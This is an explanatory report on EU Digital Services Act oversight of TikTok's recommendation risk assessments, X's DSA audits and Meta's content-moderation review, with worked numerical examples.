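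### TikTok's four ratings

Isola (2026), a legal researcher, reviews TikTok's risk assessment in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* TikTok acknowledges that recommendations based on past behaviour may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm well-being even if every video follows TikTok's rules. The company calls this problem "Concentrated Content".

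TikTok rates this risk as part of a wider category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes spending too long on the app, comparing oneself with others, and dangerous challenges. The whole category has one set of ratings:

| Rating | TikTok's assessment |
|---|---|
| Severity | Medium-High |
| Probability | Likely |
| Inherent risk, before safeguards | Medium-High |
| Residual risk, after safeguards | Medium |

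Companies usually derive such ratings from a risk matrix, a grid that assigns a risk level to each combination of severity and probability. The matrix below is invented, but it gives the same inherent risk as TikTok's assessment.

| Severity | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Very likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | Medium-High | High | High |
| Medium-High | Medium | Medium | **Medium-High** | High |
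| Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium-High |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

On this grid, safeguards can lower the risk to Medium by making harm less probable, which moves the rating one column to the left, or less severe, which moves it down a row. To check the result, an outsider would need to know which of the two had changed and the evidence for the change.

The word "likely" is also ambiguous unless it is defined as likely for one user or likely across the whole platform. If a feed seriously harms one user in 10,000 each year, serious harm is very unlikely for any one user, but on a platform with 100 million users it happens to 10,000 people a year. A company could therefore defend rating the same harm "unlikely" or "very likely".

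Broad categories also hide large changes. Suppose "possible" means that a harm affects 1 to 10 users in 10,000 and "likely" means 10 to 100. A safeguard that cuts the number from 90 to 11 leaves the rating at "likely", while one that cuts it from 11 to 9 lowers the rating to "possible". The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox described this and other faults of risk matrices in 2008. A matrix can still help a company decide which risks to examine first, but a drop of one level is weak evidence that a safeguard works.

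### How the safeguards work

TikTok's main safeguard against concentrated content is a set of dispersion models meant to break up series of similar permitted videos. In *Measuring Risk*, Chapman and Steinberg (2026) of the Knight-Georgetown Institute list some of these videos' topics: borderline extreme dieting and fitness, adult nudity and sexual activity, and "mental health narratives". According to Isola, TikTok does not say how much repetition it allows, only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

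Any such limit depends on software that can recognise the topic. For example, 50 of the next 100 videos in someone's feed might be about sadness before dispersion. The classifier recognises 30 of them and misses 20. If the limit is 10, the dispersion model replaces 20 of the recognised videos. TikTok would then count 10 sad videos, but the user would see 30. The user would see even more if some of the replacements were also sad videos that the classifier had missed.

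TikTok also lets users adjust how often certain topics appear, filter out videos by keyword or hashtag, refresh the feed and mark a video as "not interested". These tools depend on the user noticing the problem and wanting to change it, and someone in a depressive episode may do neither.

### From the evidence to the rating

TikTok supports its residual rating partly with removal figures. According to the figures Chapman and Steinberg quote, between July 2024 and March 2025 TikTok removed 20,766 videos under its policy on suicide and self-harm and 57,325 under its policy on dangerous activities and challenges, after users reported them. Isola points out that dispersion applies to videos that TikTok permits, so the removal figures don't show whether it works.

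The figures are hard to interpret even for banned videos. A rise could mean that TikTok got better at finding them, that users reported more of them, or that people posted more of them.

By March 2025, 2,619,937 people in the EU had used TikTok's tool for filtering keywords or hashtags. This is less than 3 per cent of TikTok's users there, who number well over 100 million. The figure doesn't show what people were filtering, which could be anything from videos about self-harm to spoilers for a television series, or whether the filtered topics stayed out of their feeds.

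Internal TikTok documents from American lawsuits show that a screen time tool can be widely adopted and still have little effect. Chapman and Steinberg report that between 77 and 91 per cent of users had a daily screen time reminder in 2024, largely because TikTok had turned it on by default. But in the company's A/B tests of its screen time tools, minors' use fell by only about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 minutes at weekends. Only about 1.5 per cent of users had adopted reminders to take a break, and 91 per cent of those who saw a "take a break" video watched less than five seconds of it.

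TikTok's managers had also limited how well the tools could work. They were willing to accept a 5 per cent drop in the time that minors and excessive users spent on the app, and product teams treated this as a guardrail metric. For a teenager who watches for four hours a day, that is 12 minutes. A tool that halved her viewing would have been far more effective but would have exceeded the limit. Facebook created the same conflict when it judged limits on reshares by their effect on its interaction score.

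These documents call for caution because most of those released so far support the plaintiffs' case, many are undated, and they cover American users and time spent on the app, not repetition. An allegation from October 2026 raises a more serious problem for adoption figures. According to The News International's *TikTok allegedly used 'Placebo' safety tools on teens in engagement experiments* (2026), a lawsuit in New York claims that TikTok ran "placebo" experiments on young people who tried to turn on a safety feature. If that is true, a count of people using the feature could include some for whom it did nothing.

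Finally, a single rating for four kinds of harm can conceal a failure in one of them. Suppose extended use seriously harms 40 users in 100,000, and concentrated content, social comparison and dangerous challenges harm 20 each. New safeguards reduce the number harmed by extended use to 20 and by dangerous challenges to 5, but leave the other two unchanged. The total falls from 100 to 65, which might well justify a lower rating, even though concentrated content harms as many users as before. The single rating also combines adults with minors, although TikTok describes their risks separately.

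### The experiment that could have measured dispersion

TikTok once had a control group, which gave it a much better way to find out whether dispersion worked. To create the group, TikTok withheld its safeguard against harmful "filter bubbles" from 10 per cent of American users, about 15 million people, according to a confidential 2023 company document described in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026).

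One of them was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York. TikTok assigned him to the group in January 2022, and he died by suicide the next month. The company later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks, an average of 540 a day. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* that 73 per cent had themes such as sadness or mental health struggles but broke no rule. Almost 10 per cent did break the rules, and only those would have been included in a measure of prevalence.

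One person's history cannot show that the safeguard would have changed his feed, much less saved his life. TikTok could measure the safeguard's effect on feeds by comparing how many people in each of the two groups had feeds dominated by sadness or dieting. This would be far stronger support for a residual risk rating than removal figures.

According to the document, however, TikTok wanted to measure the effect on daily active users and other core metrics. US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the company, asking it to explain by 1 September what the experiment had found about repetitive exposure. The Office of Senator Blackburn (2026) released the letter in August. A TikTok spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users".

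The senators called the experiment depraved, although they accepted that testing for effectiveness is common practice. A platform that gives a new safeguard to everyone at once may never learn whether it works. But a test that measured exposure could have used a control group much smaller than 15 million people. If one user in 1,000 had a dangerously concentrated feed, and the safeguard reduced that rate by a fifth, a test with about 350,000 people in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

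TikTok could also have left out minors or begun with offline replay, although it might still have needed a live test later. Medical researchers also withhold promising treatments from control groups, and many of their trials have an independent committee that can stop them early if one group is doing worse.

### The Commission's preliminary findings

The Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026, on addictive design in February, the protection of minors in July, and rabbit holes in November. TikTok may examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether the company broke the law. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover. In early November 2026, all three sets of findings were still preliminary.

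The table compares the first and last, using the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) and Martin's report of what officials told journalists in November.

| | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised feed | Repeated recommendation of similar, potentially harmful videos |
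| Risk assessment | TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it | TikTok identified some of the risks but did not analyse them properly |
| Safeguards | Users can easily dismiss time limits, and parental controls demand time and skill from parents | Dispersion is ineffective, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and "not interested" stops working after a while |
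| Changes sought | Turn off infinite scroll over time, add effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender system | Base recommendations on what users say they want, not on signals such as viewing time |

The November findings challenge TikTok's residual rating more directly. The officials said their investigators deliberately chose videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules, and analysed around 20,000 of them with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. The investigators also obtained internal documents and data.

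Outsiders cannot easily judge how strong this evidence is, because the officials keep their testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them. At the rate Nasca was watching, one person would take about 37 days to watch 20,000 videos. The total therefore means little unless one knows how many accounts the investigators used, what they compared the results with and how the accounts behaved. TikTok can challenge the evidence in the proceedings, but the public has to rely on the Commission's summary of it, much as it has to rely on TikTok's summary of the risk assessment.

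A TikTok spokesperson told Tech Policy Press that the February findings were a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" (*The EU Wants to Label Addictive Design a Systemic Risk*). Martin reported that the company did not immediately respond to the November findings. Three days later, Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) reported that TikTok disputed those findings too.

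In September, while its TikTok investigation was still open, the Commission introduced a draft law, the KIDS Act, that would prohibit platforms from relying only on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials said the investigation had directly inspired this provision. In the simple model above, such a rule would weaken the link between watching sad videos and getting more of them. The hazard would remain, since a teenager may also ask for such videos.

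### A test that the feed could fail

TikTok and the Commission disagree about whether the safeguards are effective, and neither has published a result that would settle the matter. Meßmer and Degeling's risk scenarios are a way to define such a result. Their method has four steps. Auditors first study the platform and decide whom to involve, such as developers, researchers, lawyers and people the risk affects. They then write and prioritise the scenarios, choose measurements, and evaluate the results in a report detailed enough for others to repeat the work. Like STPA, the method starts from the harm instead of from a list of existing safeguards.

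The next table presents the hazard on TikTok as a scenario of this kind. The numbers are invented, and the pass criterion is not among the elements that Meßmer and Degeling list.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Affected person | A 16-year-old in a personal crisis who has lingered on several videos about sadness |
| Harm | Her depression worsens after videos about sadness or self-harm fill more than a quarter of her feed on at least three days in a week |
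| Feature | The For You ranking, with dispersion switched on |
| Measurement | The share of a random sample of users aged 13 to 17 who had such a feed in a given week |
| Pass criterion | The whole 95 per cent confidence interval is below 10 users in 100,000 |

Under this criterion, a platform cannot pass just because it collected too little data. Suppose TikTok samples 200,000 teenagers and finds 12 with such a feed. The rate is 6 in 100,000, but the confidence interval runs from about 3 to 10.5. Its upper end is just over the limit, so the For You feed fails. With 24 such feeds in a sample of 400,000, the rate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 4 to 9 and the For You feed passes.

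As with prevalence, the result would depend on accurate labels. The sample would also leave out children who claim to be adults, because TikTok's assessment defines younger users by the age they declare. And TikTok would record which teenagers watch videos about depression, which is sensitive information. It could limit the privacy risk by calculating the totals internally and deleting the individual records.

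The hardest part is choosing the threshold. Nobody knows how many sad videos are too many, and the number surely varies from person to person. A quarter of the feed on three days a week is a guess, which researchers could improve by asking teenagers about their mood and comparing their answers with what they watched. People recovering from an eating disorder or a bereavement should also have a say in the limit, since it could hide videos that help them. Even passing the test would only be evidence of how many such videos users saw, not of whether the videos harmed them.

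The threshold would still be useful if TikTok published it before measuring. TikTok could not then change it after seeing the results, and critics could dispute a specific number instead of the word "Medium".

### Assessments by other platforms

TikTok's assessment is fairly typical. Chapman and Steinberg found that both TikTok and Meta mostly described their policies and tools, with few figures on whether these reduce harm. Meta reported, for example, that in the first quarter of 2025 it removed 6.8 million items from Facebook under its policy on suicide, self-injury and eating disorders, and that it found 98.9 per cent of them before a user reported them. That percentage covers only the items Meta removed. If Meta found 989 items itself, removed 11 more after user reports and missed another 5,000, the figure would still be 98.9 per cent.

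Meta has more relevant data. In an internal presentation that emerged in the American lawsuits, it said that bullying, suicide and self-injury content, and violence and incitement were each more than twice as prevalent for teenagers as for the average user. It also knew that only 0.029 per cent of users used Instagram's "Not Interested" feature between November 2023 and April 2024. Meta lists user controls among its safeguards against the risks of its recommender systems, so regulators would want to know how few people use this one.

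Other reviewers reached similar conclusions. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, or ECNL (2026), found that TikTok rated its residual risk to fundamental rights as "Medium in Year 3" without giving the assessment behind it. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the campaign groups Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), examined how platforms handled risks to elections and civic debate. It found no substantive change in the platforms' November 2025 reports. All these reviewers want platforms to disclose more, and they could judge only what was public. Regulators can demand internal data, so a thin public report does not prove that a company did no serious analysis.

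The reports still have some value. In *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*, Bernard (2025) calls them rare documents in which technology companies publicly confront the risks their platforms may pose. TikTok had to publish both its removal figures and its claim about dispersion. Otherwise, Isola could not have shown that the figures do not support the claim.

The Act also requires an annual overview of the most prominent and recurrent risks and of measures against them. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), a body of national regulators, published its second overview with the Commission on 1 July and gave particular attention to protecting minors. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the Board's first overview, argued that the Board needs to examine the platforms' assessments critically and draw on research by academics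 and civil society. Platforms can use a catalogue of common safeguards to check for gaps, but if the catalogue only repeats what companies say they do, an untested measure may look like good practice because many companies list it.

### How much choice to leave the platforms

The Act does not prescribe a method for these assessments, and there are good reasons for that. A limit on similar videos makes sense for TikTok but not for a shopping site, where someone looking for a winter coat wants to see many of them. Platforms also know their own systems better than a regulator does, and can respond to a new trend in days. If the law set one limit for every platform, companies might focus on meeting it and neglect harms it did not cover.

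But this freedom creates problems for platforms as well as the public. The law firm Slaughter and May describes Articles 34 and 35 as a system of "self-incrimination", where a company explains why its service is dangerous and the Commission decides whether it has done enough. The firm argues that one would expect the law or official guidance to state clearly which risks a platform must assess. Without that clarity, a company can assess its risks honestly and still not know what counts as adequate. It also has a reason to write vaguely, since any precise admission could help the Commission build a case.

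For each serious risk, a regulator could let the platform choose its own measurement and pass criterion but require it to explain and publish both before collecting the data. For example, TikTok might count teenagers with concentrated feeds, while Pinterest might count people who repeatedly see images of extreme thinness. The Commission could reject a criterion that was too lenient. If the feed failed, the company would have to change the safeguard or explain publicly why it considered the remaining risk acceptable.

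## How X was audited

The yearly audits that the DSA requires also cover platforms' risk assessments. Each platform chooses its own auditor, and X hired a different firm for each of the first two rounds. The two firms treated X's risk assessment very differently.

### What the auditors do

Most DSA auditors follow ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial statements. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) traces the standard's methods to financial auditing and lists five kinds of evidence. The table uses invented examples to apply them to the Act's duty to offer users a feed that is not based on profiling.

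| Kind of evidence | What the auditor might do |
|---|---|
| Inspection | Read the code and settings behind the option |
| Observation | Watch an employee switch the option on |
| Inquiry | Ask engineers which personal data the feed still uses |
| Confirmation | Ask an outside data supplier what it provides for the feed |
| Re-performance | Switch the option on independently and see whether it works as documented |

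The Commission's rules require relevant, sufficient and reliable evidence, but they don't specify how much is sufficient. The auditor aims for "reasonable assurance", which X's first auditor described as "a level of comfort short of a guarantee".

The auditor rates each obligation separately, on the same three-point scale as the overall opinion. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so the overall opinion carries little information, and the conclusions on individual obligations are more informative. If an auditor examines 75 obligations and each has an independent 6 per cent chance of a negative conclusion, the chance of a negative overall opinion is 99 per cent.

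### What FTI Consulting found

FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit* (2024) covered X's first year under the Act, to August 2024. The firm followed standards from ISACA, an association of information-systems auditors, instead of ISAE 3000. It reached negative conclusions on two central duties: examining how X's systems, such as recommender systems, influence systemic risks, and reducing those risks.

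FTI wanted a full risk assessment of each recommender system. It also objected to how X had treated its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves some borderline posts up but limits their spread. Albert explains in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that X had counted the policy only as a safeguard, while FTI expected X to consider it as a possible source of risk too.

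Whether such a policy reduces exposure depends on what X would otherwise have done with the posts. Suppose an abusive post would get 10,000 views if X did nothing, 2,000 if X limited its reach and 200 if X removed it. Limiting a post that X would have left alone prevents 8,000 views, but limiting one that X would have removed adds 1,800. If X limits 100 posts that it would have left alone and 500 that it would have removed, total views rise by 100,000. The policy can also harm free expression, since X may hide legitimate posts from people who want to see them.

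FTI's more basic finding was that X could not confirm that its safeguards were reducing risk as intended. X told the auditors that it judged its safeguards by the amount of violating content that its systems had missed and users had reported, and FTI found no other measure of effectiveness. User reports can fall even if people see just as much harmful content. A prevalence estimate like Pinterest's would directly measure how much they see.

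These conclusions are good evidence that X had not done the analysis FTI thought the Act required, but they don't show that X was more dangerous than other platforms, because FTI did not measure how much harmful content users saw. FTI also said it had collected less evidence in some areas because X regarded the information as commercially or legally privileged.

### X's reply and its change of auditor

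A month later, X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) accepted some of the recommendations. X had already repaired a faulty route to its reporting forms, for example. But X declined to act on either of the two negative conclusions about systemic risk. The Commission had been investigating X's compliance with its systemic risk duties since December 2023, and X said it would wait for the decision because the law was unclear and FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's.

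X had a point about the uncertainty, but the uncertainty is a weak reason for not measuring whether safeguards work. X would need to know whether they work under almost any reading of a duty to take effective measures.

For the second round, X replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers 75 obligations. BDO reached a positive conclusion, with or without comments, on 51 of them. For another 14, no relevant case had arisen during the period, so BDO assessed only the design of X's processes. It reached no conclusion on the remaining 10, which the Commission was investigating. These included the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks.

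BDO still gave X a negative overall opinion because it had been unable to test those ten obligations. It wrote that the opinion would otherwise have been positive with comments. FTI's overall opinion had also been negative, but because it had found failures.

The two firms also reached different conclusions on the protection of minors, a duty both had examined. FTI reached a negative conclusion because X largely accepted whatever age users gave. X rejected FTI's recommendation to verify ages, arguing that few of its users were minors and that the technical standard FTI had suggested could conflict with the Act's limits on collecting personal data. A year later, BDO did not reach a negative conclusion on this duty. X may have improved its safeguards by then, or BDO may have applied a more lenient test.

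### Should auditors wait for the Commission?

BDO said it could not identify all the risks to X's compliance or design adequate tests because it had not received enough documentation of the Commission's reasons and criteria. Its approach follows guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group advises auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases because the Commission may have important evidence that they have not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also want to avoid the legal or professional trouble they could face if the Commission later disagreed with their opinion.

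The lawyer Daniel Holznagel has argued that this practice has a doubtful legal basis. The practice also deprives the public of the auditor's view where it would be most useful, because the Commission tends to investigate where it suspects a problem. Investigations and appeals can take years.

FTI's audit shows that an auditor can reach conclusions without the Commission's file. FTI examined the same duties while the investigation was open and stated that its report did not prejudge the outcome. An auditor unwilling to give a conclusion could still publish its tests and results.

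Albert infers that X chose BDO because it expected the firm to withhold its opinion. The sequence of events is consistent with this but does not prove it, and the Act does not require a platform to keep its auditor. Of the 19 platforms and search engines that had been through two rounds of audits, only X and AliExpress changed firms.

### What the Commission has decided since

The Commission's December 2025 fine on X concerned transparency, including X's public database of advertisements, and did not settle the dispute over systemic risk. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), the Commission penalised X because the database lacked essential data and was hard to access. FTI, the most critical auditor of the first round, had largely passed the database, noting some problems with searching it but concluding that it contained the required information.

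In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan for correcting these failures. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that X has six months to carry it out. An independent auditor will check the changes, and the Commission says X must fully implement any recommendations, so X will not be able to decline them as it did FTI's. But according to CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain, the European Board for Digital Services considered the audit measures, and therefore the whole plan, insufficient. X's owner, Elon Musk, is trying to have the fine overturned, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join the case.

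The Commission is also investigating Grok, the chatbot built into X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users had it alter photographs of real people, including children, so that they appeared undressed. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that put the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. In 2024, FTI had recommended that X identify and label generated or manipulated images, but X declined. Labels would not have stopped Grok from making the pictures, but by recommending them the auditors had already raised synthetic images as a risk.

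The third round of reports was still incomplete at the start of December 2026. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found that X acknowledges in its new risk assessment that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but mostly treats them as something people make elsewhere and bring to X. An auditor that followed the industry group's guidance might well withhold its conclusion on whether this assessment was adequate.

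### How other platforms fared

In the first round, X was the only platform to receive negative conclusions on its duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. Auditors withheld conclusions on these duties for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress. Most other platforms received positive conclusions, often with comments. Albert found that the auditors largely checked procedures, such as whether a platform had documented its process and linked each risk to a safeguard. For example, several recommended clearer rules on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, without saying whether any particular feature should have had one.

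KPMG has counted the results of both rounds. It also audits platforms, including TikTok, so it has an interest in how well the system appears to work.

| Result | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall opinions that were negative | 84% | 83% |
| Conclusions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Part of what KPMG calls a steady improvement may come from how the percentages are calculated. The last three rows add up to 100 per cent, so they appear to leave out obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. Suppose a platform has 100 obligations and would receive negative conclusions on 11. If the Commission investigates five of those 11 and the auditor withholds its conclusions on them, the negative share falls from 11 per cent to 6.3 per cent (6 out of 95), although the platform has changed nothing. It is unclear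 how much of the actual decline happened this way, since platforms also corrected faults that auditors had pointed out.

Auditors also treated open investigations differently. X's auditor gave a negative overall opinion because of them, while the auditor for Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion.

Auditors are much stricter about precise duties than about vague ones. In 2025, 43 per cent of platforms received a negative conclusion on the duty to tell people promptly what was decided about content they had reported and how to appeal, while only 9 per cent received one on the duty to reduce systemic risks. An auditor can check whether a notice arrived and what it contained, but the Act does not specify how far a platform must reduce the risk of, say, self-harm.

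No platform received a negative conclusion on recommender systems in 2025. The audited duties are to explain the main factors behind recommendations and to give users options, so a platform could get a perfect result while showing users a feed full of harmful videos.

### The same duty, different tests

Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors examined three duties at four platforms in the first round. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

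| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the feed selects content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the option was available and easy to find | Could not establish that the options worked throughout the audit period |
| Show known minors no ads based on profiling | Reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users had stated | Did not examine how TikTok determines age, because of a Commission investigation |
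| Allow no ad targeting by sensitive data, such as health | Checked that advertisers could not select such data | Relied on a contract that made the data controller responsible | Tested whether TikTok blocked ads containing forbidden keywords |

EY used different tests for the same duty at YouTube and at Meta's two platforms, so the variation is not only due to having different auditors. Each test can also miss problems that another would catch. For example, a keyword filter might block an ad that mentions depression but fail to stop an advertiser from targeting people who watch videos about loneliness late at night.

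Solarova and colleagues also found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted they lacked evidence, while the other platforms received positive conclusions despite similar difficulties. If that pattern continues, auditors who are candid about the limits of their tests will make their clients look worse. The comparison covers only four reports, and the researchers could not see the confidential annexes, where the auditors may have described their tests more fully.

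### Checking a control and checking behaviour

An auditor can learn less from sampling a recommender system's output than from sampling a company's payments. A rule that two managers must approve every payment above 10,000 euros will work the same way tomorrow unless someone changes or evades it, so testing it on a sample of payments tells the auditor a good deal about the rest of the year. A recommender system changes as it learns from new data, and the platform may be running dozens of A/B tests, so the auditor's account may have a different version of the feed from another user's.

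Suppose an auditor tests a button that resets a user's recommendations. In the previous section's simple model of TikTok's feed, videos about sadness grow from 1 to 56 per cent of a feed within a week. The auditor presses the button, sees the share drop back to 1 per cent and correctly reports that the control exists and works. But if the user keeps lingering on sad videos, the share returns to 56 per cent a week later. The Commission described the same kind of failure in its preliminary finding that refreshing TikTok's feed helps only briefly.

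KPMG's auditors could see that the options existed at TikTok, but they could not get enough evidence about all the changes to the recommender systems during the period to conclude that the options had kept working.

### Testing with simulated users

Solarova and colleagues propose adding behavioural tests, which they call algorithmic auditing. The tests use sock puppets like those in studies of amplification, or people who follow the same kind of script. They can run for weeks, and using the same measure on several platforms makes the results easier to compare.

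In their example, an auditor tests whether a platform profiles minors for advertising. One group of accounts has stated ages of 14 to 17 and the other 18 to 25, with the same mix of interests, genders and countries. Each account first builds up a history by searching for and watching videos on a topic such as fitness or gaming. It then uses the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days, while the auditor counts ads on that topic. If the minors' accounts do not see significantly fewer of these ads than the adults' accounts, the auditor concludes that the platform is profiling minors.

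This decision rule is flawed because the result can depend on how many ads the auditor collects. Suppose 24 per cent of the minors' ads match their interests, compared with 34 per cent of the adults'. If the auditor collects 100 ads from each group and treats them as independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 12.5 percentage points, so the difference is not significant and the platform fails. With 1,000 ads from each group, the margin is about 4 points and the same platform passes. Passing would not establish compliance either, because the Act bans such ads for known minors rather than just requiring fewer of them.

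A better test would compare minors' accounts with one another. After building different histories, the fitness accounts and the gaming accounts would all watch the same neutral videos. If the fitness accounts then saw more fitness ads, the platform would probably be using their histories. The accounts would need to watch the same videos because an ad can match the current video without any profiling.

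Behavioural tests also take a lot of work to build. Auditors need separate software for each platform and must adapt it for each question. Researchers usually write the scenarios by hand, so the scenarios cover few of the ways people use a platform. Solarova and colleagues add that other researchers have found such audits hard to replicate, partly because platforms change so quickly. Behavioural tests also can't show whether a company's compliance officer has any influence, which FTI investigated by examining X's internal organisation. Solarova and colleagues therefore want these tests to supplement rather than replace conventional audits.

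### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

The Act rules out the most obvious conflicts of interest. FTI had to declare that its fee did not depend on the result, and that its audit team had done no other work for X in the previous 12 months and would do none in the following 12. A firm may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. But auditors know that a platform can still replace them after one critical report.

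This pressure does not always make auditors lenient. Auditors paid by platforms gave 19 of 23 services a negative overall opinion in 2025. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI has found the pornography site Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row, so at least one platform kept a critical auditor. Pornhub still refuses to introduce site-wide age verification.

Solarova and colleagues mention rotating audit firms as one possible reform. Rotation helps when an auditor has grown too close to a client, but that was hardly X's problem with FTI. A fixed term of, say, three years would address both problems if the platform could not end it early without a regulator's consent. But a platform could then be stuck with an incompetent auditor, and each new firm would have to learn a very complicated system from scratch.

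Another option is a publicly funded auditor. The Commission already charges very large platforms a yearly supervision fee under the Act, and a similar levy could pay for audits without letting platforms choose their auditors. But the auditor would be judging how private companies handle political speech, and governments would have an interest in its findings. It would need protection from political pressure, including from the Commission, which would otherwise be both investigating X and paying for the evidence against it.

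## How people review Meta's moderation decisions

Audits examine a platform's procedures once a year, but people can challenge Meta's decision about a particular post sooner. They can ask the company to reconsider, take the case to an outside dispute body, or appeal to the Oversight Board, a panel Meta set up in 2020. These remedies depend on people who can judge posts against the rules, although Meta is giving much of its own review work to language models.

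### From classifier to reviewer

Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes how moderation is divided between software and human reviewers. When the software rates a post as nearly certain to break a rule, it may remove the post without anyone seeing it. Less certain cases go to human reviewers. Meta does not publish its thresholds, so the example below uses invented ones, applied to 100,000 posts of which 3,000 violate a policy.

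| Classifier score | Posts | Truly violating | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 2,000 | 1,960 | Software removes them |
| 0.6 to 0.95 | 1,000 | 750 | A person decides |
| Below 0.6 | 97,000 | 290 | They stay up unless someone reports them |

Suppose reviewers decide nine out of ten cases correctly. They would then remove 675 of the 750 violations they receive and 25 of the 250 posts that break no rules. If the software instead removed every post scoring above 0.6, Meta would catch 75 more violations but wrongly remove 225 more posts.

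According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Facebook removed 23.8 million items of ordinary user content in the EU in the first half of 2025, 81 per cent of them automatically. The automated share was 99 per cent for spam but only 11 per cent for violence and incitement, where a threat and a joke between friends may use the same words.

### Who gets reviewed first

Reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported. Meta says too much of that time went to trivial or harmless posts, so it now ranks cases by severity, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to violate a policy. Meta does not say how it combines the three. Multiplying them would be risky, as this invented example shows.

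| Post | Severity, 1 to 10 | Expected views | Probability of violation | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely shared insult | 2 | 20,000 | 0.8 | 32,000 |
| Possible threat against a mayor | 8 | 3,000 | 0.5 | 12,000 |
| Classmates urging a girl to kill herself | 10 | 40 | 0.9 | 360 |

The most dangerous post is reviewed last because few people will see it. Meta says it prioritizes severe content that could lead to harm offline, so its real system probably avoids this mistake. An outsider would need to know how long the slowest severe cases wait to check this. Meta reports only a median of 9.2 hours for users' notices of illegal content, and that median could stay the same even if some cases took weeks.

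When a user reports a post under Meta's own rules, software can close the report without human review. In the EU, people review every notice that alleges illegal content, except duplicates.

### Three uses of human review

Reviewing a post before Meta acts on it prevents wrongful removals, but a harmful post stays up until someone reviews it. When review comes after action, Meta can remove the post at once, but it corrects mistakes only if someone complains. For quality control, people also re-examine a sample of decisions to find out how often they are wrong.

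Meta reviews its moderation decisions in three ways. Before fully launching a new classifier, it runs the classifier without letting it act on posts and records what it would have done, and people check the results. After launch, Meta watches for unusual numbers of appeals and restored posts. It also regularly audits random samples of decisions by both software and human reviewers. These audits could give a real error rate, but the accuracy figure in Meta's Facebook report is the "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that Meta later reversed.

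### Checking the reviewers

The simplest check is to have two reviewers label the same posts without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they label 1,000 posts as follows.

| | Reviewer B: violating | Reviewer B: innocent |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A: violating** | 40 | 30 |
| **Reviewer A: innocent** | 30 | 900 |

They agree on 940 posts, or 94 per cent, but most of that agreement is on harmless posts. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

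kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each reviewer labels 7 per cent of posts as violating. If they chose those posts at random, they would agree on 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93 = 87 per cent of posts. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Of the 100 posts that at least one reviewer labelled as violating, both reviewers labelled only 40 as violating.

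When two reviewers disagree, a third can break the tie or a policy expert can decide. If each of three reviewers is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, their majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. In practice, reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult posts, so the gain is smaller.

Agreement between reviewers doesn't guarantee a correct decision. In one Oversight Board case, two reviewers removed a post that Meta's exception for reporting on dangerous organisations allowed. Meta could not explain why, partly because it does not require reviewers to record their reasons. An expert can overrule both reviewers, but without their reasons it is hard to tell whether the rule was unclear or the reviewers were poorly trained or in a hurry.

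Audits of individual reviewers need large samples too. If a reviewer who is right 95 per cent of the time has 50 decisions checked, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so a manager could easily mistake her for one who is right 90 per cent of the time.

### Experts, crowdworkers and language models

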